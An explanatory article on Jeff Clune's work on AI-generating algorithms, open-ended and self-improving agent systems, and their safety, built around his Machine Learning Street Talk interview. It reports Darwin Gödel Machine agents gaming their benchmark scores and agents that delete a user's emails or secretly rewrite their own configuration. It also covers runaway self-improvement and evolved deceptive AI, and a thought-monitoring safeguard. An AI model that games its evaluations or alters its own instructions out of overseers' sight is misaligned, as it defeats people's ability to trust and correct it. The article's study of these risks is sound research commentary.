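# Jeff Clune on Machine Learning Street Talk: AI-generating algorithms and AI risk

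## What is the interview about, and what is an AI-generating algorithm?

*Jeff Clune - Agent AI Needs Darwin* is an interview with the computer scientist Jeff Clune that the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released on 4 January 2025. Clune wants to build algorithms that learn how to produce general AI by themselves, so that people no longer have to design the parts and join them by hand. He calls these AI-generating algorithms, or AI-GAs. General AI here means AI roughly as smart as humans, or smarter, and Clune also thinks it carries serious risks.

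Tim Scarfe, who runs the show, conducts the interview, and the recording lasts two hours and 13 seconds. The date is consistent with the podcast's feed, which dates the next episode, with the AI researcher François Chollet, to 9 January.

At the time of the interview, Clune was a professor at the University of British Columbia (UBC), held a research chair at the Vector Institute in Toronto and was a senior research advisor to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Jeff Clune CV* lists a bachelor's degree (1999) and a master's (2005) in philosophy, followed by a doctorate in computer science (2010). He then taught at the University of Wyoming and helped lead a start-up, Geometric Intelligence. Uber bought the start-up, and Uber AI Labs grew out of it. Clune wrote his paper on AI-GAs while working at Uber AI Labs. From 2020 to 2022 he led a research team at OpenAI, and a year after the interview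 he co-founded a company, Recursive.

The conversation starts with evolution. According to the chapter list from Machine Learning Street Talk, the first half hour or so covers open-ended algorithms, the problem of getting a machine to recognise what is interesting, and "Darwin-complete" search spaces, which include any environment a computer can simulate. Scarfe and Clune then compare programs written in code with neural networks, and discuss AI agents that learn to imitate human thinking as well as behaviour. The middle of the interview includes about 23 minutes on safety and governance, including the limits of alignment (making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend), open-source AI and global control of development. The last 40 minutes or so return to agents, continual learning and evolutionary biology, and end with Clune's path from philosophy into AI. The show notes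 contain only these headings and a short summary. The arguments behind them are in Clune's papers and talks, especially the 2019 paper that introduced AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs).

### The manual path

Clune thinks most AI researchers are following a plan that few of them state, which he calls the manual approach in *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019). Researchers first discover the components that intelligence might require, and later a group works out how to assemble them into one very complex machine. A typical machine-learning paper contributes to the first phase by introducing or refining a single component, such as convolution (which lets a network detect the same pattern anywhere in an image) or a form of external memory. Clune lists more than fifty candidates in a table he calls "very partial". In a later interview with MIT Technology Review, which the University of British Columbia (2021)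 excerpted, he said researchers are looking for building blocks without knowing what they are or how many they will need.

Clune calls assembling the components Herculean. If a designer can include or omit each of thirty components, there are 2³⁰ possible combinations, about a billion, even before choosing a variant of each component or deciding how to connect them. Components also interact, so one that works well with some may work badly with others, and testing each alone will not reveal this. Debugging is also hard, because when a machine made of a hundred opaque learned modules fails, engineers have little evidence about which module to change. The most ambitious combinations Clune could point to in 2019 joined roughly six to thirteen components, while general AI might need dozens or hundreds.

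He also describes a social obstacle. Science rewards small teams that publish a few papers a year, but assembling the pieces might take a very large team working for years on one project, "something akin to an Apollo program". This is his weakest point, because institutional obstacles can be removed faster than mathematical ones, and Clune himself acknowledged that laboratories such as DeepMind and OpenAI might reorganise in this way once they thought they had the pieces.

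### The three pillars

An AI-GA would give the whole job to a learning process with two loops. In the inner loop, a neural network learns a task as usual, by adjusting the strengths of its connections, called weights. The outer loop changes the conditions for that learning, keeps the changes that produce better learners, and repeats. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning how to learn. Clune's three "pillars" are what the outer loop should learn to produce: the network's architecture, its learning algorithm, and the environments in which it learns.

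A network's architecture is its pattern of connections, which affects what it can compute and how easily it trains. A search program proposes architectures, trains and scores them, and bases its next proposals on those that scored well. By 2019 such programs had found networks that beat human designs on CIFAR and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks for which, Clune notes, researchers had already heavily optimised networks by hand.

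For learning algorithms, a good example is Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML). MAML keeps a standard learning rule, gradient descent, which moves the weights a small step in whatever direction reduces error. What it searches for is the best set of starting weights, θ. For each practice task *i*, with error function *Lᵢ*, the inner loop takes a step:

θᵢ′ = θ − α∇*Lᵢ*(θ)

Here α is the step size. The outer loop then adjusts θ to minimise the sum of the errors *Lᵢ*(θᵢ′) over all tasks. Because the error is measured after the step, MAML favours starting points from which a network learns quickly, even if it performs badly at first. In other designs, the learning happens in the activity inside a recurrent network (one whose output feeds back into itself), so the outer loop could in principle find a learning rule nobody has thought of. Clune's group used meta-learning to counter catastrophic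 forgetting, the tendency of networks to overwrite old skills as they acquire new ones, and trained a network that could learn 600 tasks in sequence.

With both of these pillars, a person still chooses the tasks. The third pillar, generating the environments, would automate that too. One early attempt is the Generative Teaching Network, in which a "teacher" network generates training data for a "student" network. The program tests the student on a real task, traces its errors back through all of its training, and adjusts the teacher to produce better data. Clune reports that students trained on generated images that no person would take for digits learned to recognise real handwritten digits. He says they also learned four times faster than students given the real training images.

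That experiment had a fixed target, and Clune doubts that a fixed target can lead all the way to general AI. He borrows an example from the researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, in which someone tries to breed intelligence from bacteria by selecting for IQ test scores. This would fail because the test gives no signal until the creatures are about as clever as a child. He puts more hope in open-ended algorithms, which are meant to keep producing new and interesting things without a fixed end point. An AI-GA of this kind would generate ever more environments and agents able to cope with them, and general AI would eventually emerge as the solution to one of those environments. Life on Earth developed this way, with gazelles creating a niche for cheetahs, and cheetahs creating one for the microbes that live inside them.

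Clune's group had taken a first step with a program named POET, but he considered this the hardest and least studied of the pillars. He had suggestions but no settled answer about what to reward an environment generator for. Even with success on all three pillars, people would still choose some starting materials, such as the kinds of artificial neuron. Clune hypothesizes that an AI-GA needs fewer of these materials than the manual path does, and that they will be easier to find and combine.

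### Why it might work

His first argument comes from the history of machine learning. In computer vision, researchers first tried to program sight directly, and failed. They then wrote feature detectors by hand, such as HOG and SIFT, and used a learning algorithm to determine how to combine them. From about 2012, they had enough data and computing power for networks to learn the features too, and the fully learned systems performed better and transferred to more tasks. Clune sees the same sequence in speech recognition and translation, and the start of it in architecture design. He expects it to extend to the other parts of learning systems.

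The record supports a narrower conclusion. Learned vision replaced HOG and SIFT where people had a clear score to improve, the error rate on labelled images, and people still designed the networks' architecture. Architecture search automates that design too, again with a clear score. An environment generator has no comparable score, so the trend provides the least evidence about the pillar that Clune's plan most depends on.

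The second argument is that the method has already worked once. Darwinian evolution is a very simple algorithm, and on Earth it produced the human mind, starting from the first replicators. Clune therefore says that learning as much as possible is the only approach "we are certain can work". He has long been interested in this idea. In *New Vector Faculty Member Jeff Clune's quest to create open-ended AI systems*, he told Gormely (2022) that evolution had been innovating for 3.5 billion years and was still producing surprises, and he wondered whether people could recreate such a process inside a computer.

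This is hard to dispute as proof of possibility, but it is a much weaker guide to difficulty. Evolution had a planet and billions of years, which amounts to what Clune himself calls "unfathomable amounts of computation". There is also a selection effect. Beings who can ask the question exist only where evolution produced intelligence, so we can't infer from this one success how many similar worlds never got past microbes. Clune's paper is consistent with this concern, since one thing he hopes we would learn from AI-GAs is how likely intelligence is to emerge once the right conditions are in place.

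Clune answers the objection about computation by arguing that researchers don't need to repeat evolution in full. They can identify what made it productive, such as a growing variety of niches and competition within each of them, and build only that. He predicts that this will cut the computation required by orders of magnitude. The outer loop doesn't have to use mutation and selection either, since gradient-based methods can do the same work, so he objects to calling AI-GAs an "evolutionary approach". A wasteful search can also produce an efficient learner. Evolution was extremely slow, yet it produced people who can learn something new from a handful of examples. Finally, computing power keeps getting cheaper, and an AI-GA could use as much of it as anyone can supply. Clune cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that simple methods that can exploit massive computation tend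 to win in the long run.

Clune does not estimate how many orders of magnitude the search must shed, or how many abstraction would save, and he leaves open whether enough computation will arrive before the manual path succeeds. Overall, he thought an AI-GA was more likely to produce general AI first, but he held this view with "high uncertainty" and thought either path could win. He expected the manual path to produce better and more useful systems in the near to middle term, much as HOG and SIFT did before 2012.

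Clune wanted both paths funded, regardless of which was faster. A working AI-GA would help explain how intelligence arises from simple beginnings, while a machine built by people piece by piece would be easier to understand. Since nearly everyone was already working on the manual path, he asked the field to move a substantial share of its research investment to AI-GAs.

The two paths are less distinct than their names suggest. General AI may need only a few components, in which case the Herculean problem of the manual path would never arise. Clune answers that a system which learns everything from a few basic principles looks more like an AI-GA, so this outcome "would validate it". That makes his thesis harder to test, because the success of a simple human-designed recipe could count in its favour.

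### From a blank start to foundation models

The success of foundation models has made this boundary harder to maintain. A foundation model is a large model, such as a language model, that developers train on broad human data and then reuse for many tasks. In 2019 Clune described an AI-GA as an algorithm that "bootstraps itself up from scratch". He has since added a fourth pillar, pre-training on human data, which he regards as a catalyst for the other three. In *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Clune promises his audience "new possibilities" that these models have unlocked. On his website he lists lectures at Oxford in 2024 and Toronto in 2025 that also place AI-generating algorithms in the "era" of foundation models.

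The approach is attractive because it saves computation. Clune's team at OpenAI trained a network to imitate about eight years of online video of people playing Minecraft. After further practice by trial and error, it could make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a human player more than 20 minutes and some 24,000 actions. Clune doubts that trial and error alone would have achieved this, even with a computer the size of a planet.

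Clune had already suggested a version of this in the 2019 paper, which proposed giving the environment generator access to the internet so that it could build tasks out of real images, videos and textbooks. He presented it then as one interesting way to speed things up, but it is now central to the plan. Starting from human knowledge eases the objection about computation, because the algorithm no longer has to rediscover what people already know. It also weakens the appeal to evolution, because evolution had no human knowledge to start from. An AI-GA that begins with a language model might reach general AI sooner, but it would reveal less about how intelligence can arise from simple conditions, which was half of Clune's reason for wanting one.

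Human data also gives Clune a way to tell worthwhile novelty from pointless novelty, which an open-ended algorithm needs and the 2019 plan lacked. Nobody has found a formula for that distinction. According to the episode notes from Machine Learning Street Talk, he now has language models make the judgement in place of people.

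## How can a program keep inventing, and what have such programs achieved?

Clune's first step towards a program that generates its own learning environments was *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019). POET invented obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged robot while training neural networks to walk the robot through them.

### POET and the walking robot

Each network reads 24 numbers, such as the angle of the robot's body and the distance to obstacles ahead, and controls the motors in its hips and knees. It earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if the robot falls. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved when the robot reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

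POET starts with one flat course and one untrained network. To make new courses, it takes a course on which the network already scores 200 or more and changes the settings at random, for example by raising the stumps or widening the gaps. It keeps a new course only if its starting network scores between 50 and 300, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy. It gives priority to the courses that differ most from earlier ones. Up to 20 courses can be active at once, and POET removes the oldest to make room for new ones.

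Every course has its own network. POET trains it by testing 512 slightly altered copies and shifting the network's weights towards those that did well. POET also periodically tries the networks on each other's courses, and replaces a course's network if another does better there. In one run, a network on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch and got stuck with that gait. POET started a copy of it on a course with small stumps, where crouching made the robot stumble, and after several hundred rounds the copy had learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the copy back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the crouching network after the same amount of training.

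To check whether all this was necessary, Wang and colleagues took three hard courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new networks directly on each with the same learning method. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on the course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. The robots tended to stop at difficult obstacles, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling. The researchers also tried raising the difficulty gradually towards a target course, using as much computation as POET had spent on it. This often worked for the easier targets but fell well short of the harder ones.

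These comparisons favour POET somewhat, because every target was a course POET had already solved. POET is not guaranteed to solve a course that somebody else chooses. A fairer test compares POET with a version of itself that never moves networks between courses. That version solved no courses in the hardest category, which is good evidence that skills from one task can be essential for another in ways nobody planned.

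POET could not keep inventing forever, though, because it built its courses from a handful of adjustable settings, each with a maximum value, and the robot's body never changed. *Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledged that the original program still had trouble "balancing creativity and optimization".

### The problem of interestingness

POET's test removes tasks that are too easy or too hard, but a larger space of tasks also contains endless tasks that an agent could learn but nobody would care about. In his lecture, Clune gives the example of reciting π to more and more digits. Each version is new and learnable, so an agent could spend its whole existence on them.

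An obvious solution, rewarding an agent according to a formula for novelty, can fail because the agent may find a way to score highly without exploring. Suppose it earns a reward whenever it sees an image it has not seen before. If a television in the room shows static, the agent can stay in front of it and keep earning rewards, because every frame is new. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) connects failures of this kind to Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

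OMNI replaces the formula with a language model. These models learn from text in which people often discuss what they find interesting or boring, so Zhang and colleagues asked one which tasks an agent should learn next. They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 15 tasks they considered interesting. They added 90 dull variations, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 impossible tasks. One agent practised tasks at random, and another concentrated on tasks where its success rate was changing, a sign that it was learning. A third did the same but almost never practised tasks that the language model, GPT-3, classified as boring.

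| How the program chose tasks | Tasks learned, out of 105 possible ones | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and GPT-3's judgement | 82 | 14 |

GPT-3 did almost as well as a judge with the correct answers built in. But the researchers had decided beforehand what was boring, and they gave GPT-3 examples of how to choose. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can recognise a distinction people have already made. It is weaker evidence that a model can judge tasks unlike anything people have considered, as an open-ended program would eventually have to do.

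### OMNI-EPIC and Darwin-completeness

OMNI still worked inside ready-made worlds. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models write the worlds too. Their program repeats five steps:

1. A language model receives some related tasks from an archive, including ones that agents failed to learn, and proposes a new task in plain English. The archive starts with three tasks: crossing a bridge with gaps, climbing stairs and kicking a ball into a goal.
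2. A language model turns the proposal into Python code. The code defines the simulated world, the rewards, the conditions that end an attempt and a test for success. If it fails to run, the model receives the error message and tries to repair it, up to five times.
3. A language model compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive, and the program discards it unless the model considers it interestingly new.
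4. An agent learns the task by trial and error, starting from a network that has already solved a similar one.
5. The code checks whether the agent succeeded. Solved tasks go into the archive. If the agent fails, the language model revises the task, and after a limited number of attempts the program archives it as a failure.

The archive makes the tasks build on one another. In one run, agents had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, so the program proposed a bridge with both. An agent learned to cross that one too. After an agent failed to push a box across a moving platform, the program left pushing out of later platform tasks.

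Faldor and colleagues trained agents in five short runs. In the one they describe in most detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the language model rejected one as uninteresting. A longer run of 200 rounds produced much more elaborate tasks, such as clearing bricks and planks from a building site while avoiding a bulldozer. To save computation, the researchers skipped training in this run and assumed that agents would solve every task, so the variety of tasks is evidence only of what language models can propose.

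Writing tasks as code makes the search space Darwin-complete in principle. Python is Turing-complete, so it can express any computation, given enough time and memory, including any environment that a computer can simulate. A Python program can therefore describe a football match or a logic puzzle, which POET's settings for stumps and gaps could never do. Clune has thought of only one other Darwin-complete option, a neural network that generates the environment, as DeepMind's Genie does.

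Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the version they built is not yet Darwin-complete. It writes code for a single physics simulator, and the experiments used one robot with six possible actions. They propose letting the program install other simulators or write its own. Even then, Darwin-completeness would guarantee only that every environment is somewhere in the search space. Almost all possible programs describe nothing worth learning, so the results would depend heavily on the language model that chooses among them.

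### Can the judge be wrong?

When Faldor and colleagues removed either the archive or the requests for interesting tasks, the program produced a significantly narrower range of tasks. This result supports a more modest claim than the one in Machine Learning Street Talk's show notes for the interview, which present the language model's judgement as a guarantee that the output "always reflects authentic novelty". Faldor and colleagues measured the range by using a separate text model to place every task on a map and counting how many squares the tasks filled. This measure is fairly convincing because it doesn't rely on the judge's ratings. Their other main measure counts the solved tasks that a language model rates as interesting, so it will miss any blind spot that model and the judge may share.

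The word "always" is too strong. The judge compares each task only with the most similar ones in the archive, so it can't establish whether a task is new to the world. Faldor and colleagues searched online for copies of their environments and found none, but they could not rule out that the models were reproducing something similar from their training data. The program's success tests are also unreliable, even though it is easier to judge whether a robot has kicked a ball into a goal than whether the task was interesting. When 50 people assessed whether agents had completed their tasks, they agreed with the tests only 72.7% of the time.

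Goodhart's law also applies to a language model's judgements. A program optimized heavily for the model's approval could find tasks that sound original but teach an agent nothing. OMNI-EPIC does little optimization of this kind, because it uses the judgements to filter proposed tasks and never trains the task generator to get better ones. A system that did train on the judgements would need another way to check them.

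### Programs that improve AI agents

Clune's group then applied the same ideas to the design of AI agents. An agent here is a language model plus the code that gives it instructions and tools and sets the order of its steps. Unlike POET and OMNI-EPIC, the programs that design these agents work toward a goal that people set, usually a higher score on a benchmark.

Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Clune introduced one such program in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024). A "meta agent" looks through an archive of earlier agent designs, describes a new idea, writes it as code and reviews it twice for novelty. The program then tests the new agent on sample problems. Clune says the resulting agents outperformed leading hand-designed ones on visual puzzles and other reasoning problems. But the meta agent never changes, so it gets no better at designing agents.

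*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) removed this limit by having agents rewrite their own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and tests the result.

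It begins with one coding agent with two simple tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the program picks a parent from its archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring but leaving every agent some chance. The parent examines the records of its own test attempts, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The program tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, then tests the more promising agents on larger sets of tasks. Any agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

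After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the changes were practical improvements that a human engineer might make. For instance, agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a language model choose the best one.

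The Polyglot scores also show that results from small tests can be too high. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, over seven points more than on the full benchmark. Picking the highest scorer from many agents favours those that were lucky or happened to suit the sample. The SWE-bench figure also comes from a sample, so it may be somewhat high. Still, the gain carried over to other models and benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved agent 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also doubled the original score on Polyglot, to 28.9%.

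Two tests, each with one part of the system removed, help explain the result. In the first, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements in the other agents didn't help it make better ones. Scores rose early and then levelled off. In the second, the program had no archive and always modified the latest working agent. It made very little progress on SWE-bench, because one bad change held back everything after it. With the archive, the line of agents that led to the best one included two temporary drops in score, at rounds 4 and 56. A program that kept only its current best agent would have dropped that line.

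The first comparison matters more for the idea of self-improving AI. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at coding will also be better at improving itself, because improving itself is a coding task. The levelling-off is consistent with this assumption, at least over 80 rounds.

The agents' language model stayed the same throughout each run, as did the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. The agents were improving how they used the model, not the model itself. In principle an agent could rewrite the code that trains its model, but Zhang and colleagues left this for future work because of the computation it would take. Even without it, a run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. In some runs, agents also raised their score without making the improvement it was meant to measure.

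Later programs have changed some of the parts that stayed fixed in earlier ones. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how promising an agent's descendants are as a group.

### Automating research

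*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, which Clune and his co-authors published in Nature in March 2026, describes the AI Scientist, a system of language models that proposes research ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments, analyses the data, and writes and reviews a paper. With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. One passed the first round of peer review.

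Sakana AI, a company whose researchers helped build the system, reports that the reviewers gave this paper scores of 6, 7 and 6, better than 55% of the papers by human authors. The team had decided in advance to withdraw it. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so most human authors met the same standard, and none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. According to an article in The Point, people also helped select the most promising outputs. The system went through every stage of a research project and produced an acceptable paper, but one success in three, after human selection, is weak evidence of how often it could do so alone.

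The AI Scientist is partly open-ended. It can choose its own questions within a field and keeps an archive of ideas, but so far it works only in computer science. In UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Clune described a future version in which communities of AI agents build on their own discoveries in an "open-ended process of endless scientific discovery". He said this would take more research.

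Recursive, the company Clune co-founded, has chosen narrower problems with clearer measures of success. Its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (June 2026) gives results on three benchmarks. The company's system proposes an idea, tests it, checks that any gain is real and uses the outcome to plan the next experiment. It runs many lines of research at once.

| Benchmark | Task | Previous best | Recursive's system |
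|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Train the best small language model possible in five minutes on one chip | 0.9372 bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | Train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Make 235 small chip programs run closer to the hardware's limit | 0.699 out of 1 | 0.754 |

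A July press release published by Amazon highlighted a victory over "a two-year human leaderboard record". The system beat the speedrun record by 2.2 seconds, just under 3%, though small gains are hard to find on a task people have been optimising for years. The NanoChat result is more informative because Recursive repeated the experiment from a deliberately basic starting program. The system reduced the error from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the previous best, which dozens of people and hundreds of their AI agents had produced. Recursive cautions that its language models may already have known many of the published techniques, so the system did not necessarily rediscover them.

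Recursive's system borrows from open-ended algorithms by exploring many branches and combining the promising ones. But people chose the three benchmarks, and each provides a single number to improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine also explores freely, but to improve a fixed score that people chose. POET and OMNI-EPIC come closest to choosing their own goals, but they have done so only for simple simulated robots.

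## What dangers does Clune see, and what safeguards does he propose?

In the interview, Clune says that AI needs safety measures, especially as open-ended systems become more powerful. According to the show notes, agents might cause unintended harm, and malicious people might use AI for destruction. He calls for coalitions of democracies, global alignment protocols, and regulation of the most advanced models. This part of the conversation runs from about 0:50 to 1:17.

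Almost any powerful AI could pose both dangers. Clune's papers give a further reason to worry about the open-ended algorithms he wants to build. These algorithms are useful because they produce things their designers did not foresee, and some of those things may be harmful.

### What the designer wants and what the agents pursue

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes three things that can differ from one another. The "ideal objective" is everything the designer hopes for, including that nobody gets hurt. The "explicit incentives" are the rules the program uses to decide what to keep. The "agent incentives" are whatever the resulting agents pursue once they can learn for themselves.

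In ordinary machine learning, designers usually reward what they want directly, such as accuracy in an image classifier. The reward can still differ from the goal. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt repeatedly, and some agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine gamed their scores in a similar way. In an open-ended search, the designer deliberately rewards something other than intelligence and hopes that intelligence will emerge. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer's job to regulating an economy, where the regulator sets the rules but doesn't choose the products.

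Their main example is evolution. Suppose its ideal objective had been to produce beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentive was only to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection to that objective. Humans don't devote themselves to reproduction either. They have desires, such as hunger and lust, that led their ancestors to eat and have children. When the environment changed, these desires became less reliable guides to survival and reproduction. In rich countries, obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does, and birth control lets people have sex without having children. An AI agent could go wrong in the same way if a drive that produced good behaviour in a simulation led to different behaviour in the real world.

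Ecoffet and colleagues argue that this kind of divergence can also be good, though most safety research treats it as a failure to prevent. Reason evolved because it helped people survive, but people then used it to question their own desires and pursue things like justice and art. A society that cared only about maximum reproduction would eliminate most of these pursuits as inefficient. They contrast this with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence that turns the whole planet into paperclips. It could understand that its goal is trivial, but it never gives it up. An agent able to abandon a bad objective might be safer.

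This is a good argument against assuming that tighter control is always safer, but it isn't very reassuring. We approve of how humans turned out because we judge the result by human values, which are a product of the divergence. If evolution had been a designer who wanted as many descendants as possible, it would have considered us a failure, and people who build an AI-GA would be in that designer's position. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that a lot may depend on moral realism, the view that some ethical claims are objectively true. If it is correct, agents that reason well may be more likely to reach our moral judgements. But philosophers still disagree about moral realism, and an agent could recognise what is right without caring about it.

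### Creativity against control

Ecoffet and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a tension between creativity and control. They imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including discoveries that help people make weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other, which is safer but probably prevents much of the progress. Nobody knows how to design a system that gets most of the benefit with little of the risk.

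The evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders turned wolves into friendly dogs, and an experiment with foxes produced tame animals in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without affecting the problem they were meant to solve. One difference is that the fox breeders chose the parents in every generation, whereas the people who released the toads controlled only the start. The designer of an open-ended program can intervene in every round, as a breeder can, but the program may produce far more than a person could inspect.

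The paper offers "few confident recommendations" and instead proposes experiments on harmless systems. For example, researchers could copy a program partway through a run, let the copies continue with different random numbers, and measure how far they diverge. They could also test whether a program can find good solutions in some categories without ever producing a successful one in a forbidden category. Finally, they could change the physical constants in POET's simulator and see whether its walking robots can cope.

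### A runaway process

Clune had already written in the 2019 paper on AI-GAs that the largest ethical concern specific to this approach is that it deliberately tries to start "a runaway process" leading to intelligence superior to our own. An AI-GA might do little of interest until somebody combined the right ingredients, and then improve rapidly using an amount of computation that had achieved nothing before. A scientist could start an experiment, go to bed and wake up to find that it had worked. Clune thought this was unlikely to happen soon and expected to see signs of progress first, but he considered a sudden jump possible.

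His group's later programs have shown no such jump. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, improved over many rounds. This is only weak evidence against the scenario, because these programs were small and left their language models unchanged.

Clune also worried about the values of an AI that people had not built piece by piece. Evolution on Earth was violent and competitive, and an algorithm that copied those conditions might produce an AI that is deceptive or cruel because such traits helped its ancestors win. A researcher could do this by accident. If brutal competition were the fastest route to general AI, or if people believed it was, some organisations would have a reason to use it anyway. The resulting system would probably also be harder to understand than a hand-built one, though Clune conceded that this might not matter much because ordinary neural networks are already hard to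 interpret.

Clune warned that an AI-GA might make the AI systems themselves suffer on a huge scale. Evolution caused an enormous amount of animal suffering on the way to human intelligence, and he saw no good reason to think that complex artificial agents could never feel anything. He asked, without answering, whether society should ban algorithms that cause such suffering. He knew that many researchers would find these ideas fantastical, and wrote that raising them was risky for his career. He defended doing so by arguing that people would prepare for an asteroid with a 1% chance of ending civilisation.

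In the 2019 paper, Clune relies mostly on researchers to prevent all this. He asks them to do safety research specifically on AI-GAs, stay in constant contact with safety specialists and take precautions in their own experiments. Clune says in his lecture that when his group built its program for designing agents, they ran the agents in containers, which isolate software from the rest of a computer, and monitored them. The group saw no dangerous behaviour. He adds that more work is needed, such as giving the agents a written set of principles to follow.

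### Safety tests for a system that keeps changing

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026; first appeared in 2025) that such precautions are not enough, and they want developers to address the risks of open-ended agents before deploying them widely. They list seven problems, including unpredictability, misalignment, wasted resources and the difficulty of tracing how a system reached a result.

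Their argument about unpredictability starts from a definition. Suppose an observer watches a system for a while and then stops learning. Call the observer's predictions at that moment *M*, and let *L*(*M*, *A*) be the error those predictions make about a later product *A*. The system is novel if, for every future product *A*, there is some still later product *B* that is harder to predict:

E[*L*(*M*, *B*)] > E[*L*(*M*, *A*)]

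Here E means the expected value. A fixed observer will therefore always encounter products that are harder to predict, so a safety test today can't show that everything the system makes later will be safe.

The conclusion about one-off tests is sound, but being unpredictable is different from being dangerous. A chess player can't foresee a strong program's moves but can be fairly sure it will win. The definition also requires the system to be learnable, meaning that an observer who keeps watching predicts it better than one who stopped earlier. This supports the continuous oversight that Sheth and colleagues recommend, which adapts along with the system.

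They also cite recent incidents involving OpenClaw, a software agent that carries out tasks on people's computers. One user had told the agent to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software discarded that instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's emails. Another agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. The second case is better evidence for the argument, because the agent was changing the instructions meant to guide it. The email case looks more like an ordinary memory failure, which could affect an agent with no open-ended features.

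Sheth and colleagues also present safety, speed and novelty as an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must worsen the third. This plausibly describes commercial pressure, but they do not prove that the trade-off is unavoidable. Better monitoring tools, for example, might make a system safer without slowing it down.

Sheth and colleagues differ most clearly from Clune's own papers on open-endedness over who should act. Clune asks scientists to be careful, while Sheth and colleagues want policymakers to mandate audits of sufficiently capable open-ended systems. They also want companies to test their safeguards rigorously and assess catastrophic risks with outside experts. At one point they call for addressing the risks "before further development", though they later deny wanting to constrain development broadly.

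### Reading an agent's thoughts

Clune has also worked on a technical safeguard. In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) propose training agents on recordings of people who think out loud while they act, such as YouTube videos of players explaining their moves in a game. The agent learns to produce the thoughts as well as the actions. If it states its plans in plain language, a monitor can read them and intervene. Their example is a self-driving car that plans to run a red light to save its passenger time.

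The agent has two parts. One writes a thought, based on the task, what the agent has seen so far and its earlier thoughts. The other chooses an action, based on the task, what the agent has seen and the current thought. Training adjusts both parts to minimise this quantity, added up over every step of the recordings:

−α log P(recorded thought) − log P(recorded action)

P is the probability the agent assigns to what the demonstrator actually thought or did. The number α, which Hu and Clune set to 2, determines how much weight the thoughts get.

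They tested the idea in BabyAI, a simple two-dimensional world of nine rooms containing coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors. The agent sees only a small area in front of it and receives written missions, such as picking up one object and then putting another beside a door. The thoughts came from a hand-coded program, not from people. The program solved a million missions, and the researchers translated its internal states into sentences such as "open red door to explore". They also added some random thoughts and actions to imitate the noise in real videos.

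The agent learned faster than one trained only on actions and performed better at the end. A version with the same structure but no training on thoughts also did worse, so the improvement did not come simply from a larger network. The advantage grew as the missions became less like those in training. When the researchers supplied correct thoughts from the solver program, the agent succeeded almost every time, which suggests that its remaining weakness was in planning.

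Readable thoughts also helped with debugging. An early version did well in training but got stuck in testing, switching back and forth between wrong plans. Its thoughts helped the researchers see that it had practised only with perfect thoughts and had never learned to recover from a mistake. They fixed this by gradually making it rely on its own thoughts during training.

In the safety experiment, Hu and Clune declared certain actions unsafe after training and stopped the agent whenever its thoughts showed that it was about to take one. They call this "Precrime Intervention". In separate tests, they prohibited touching anything red, picking up any ball, and picking up the object that the mission asked for. The intervention prevented almost all of the unsafe actions without retraining, even in the third test, where the agent had learned to do what they now prohibited.

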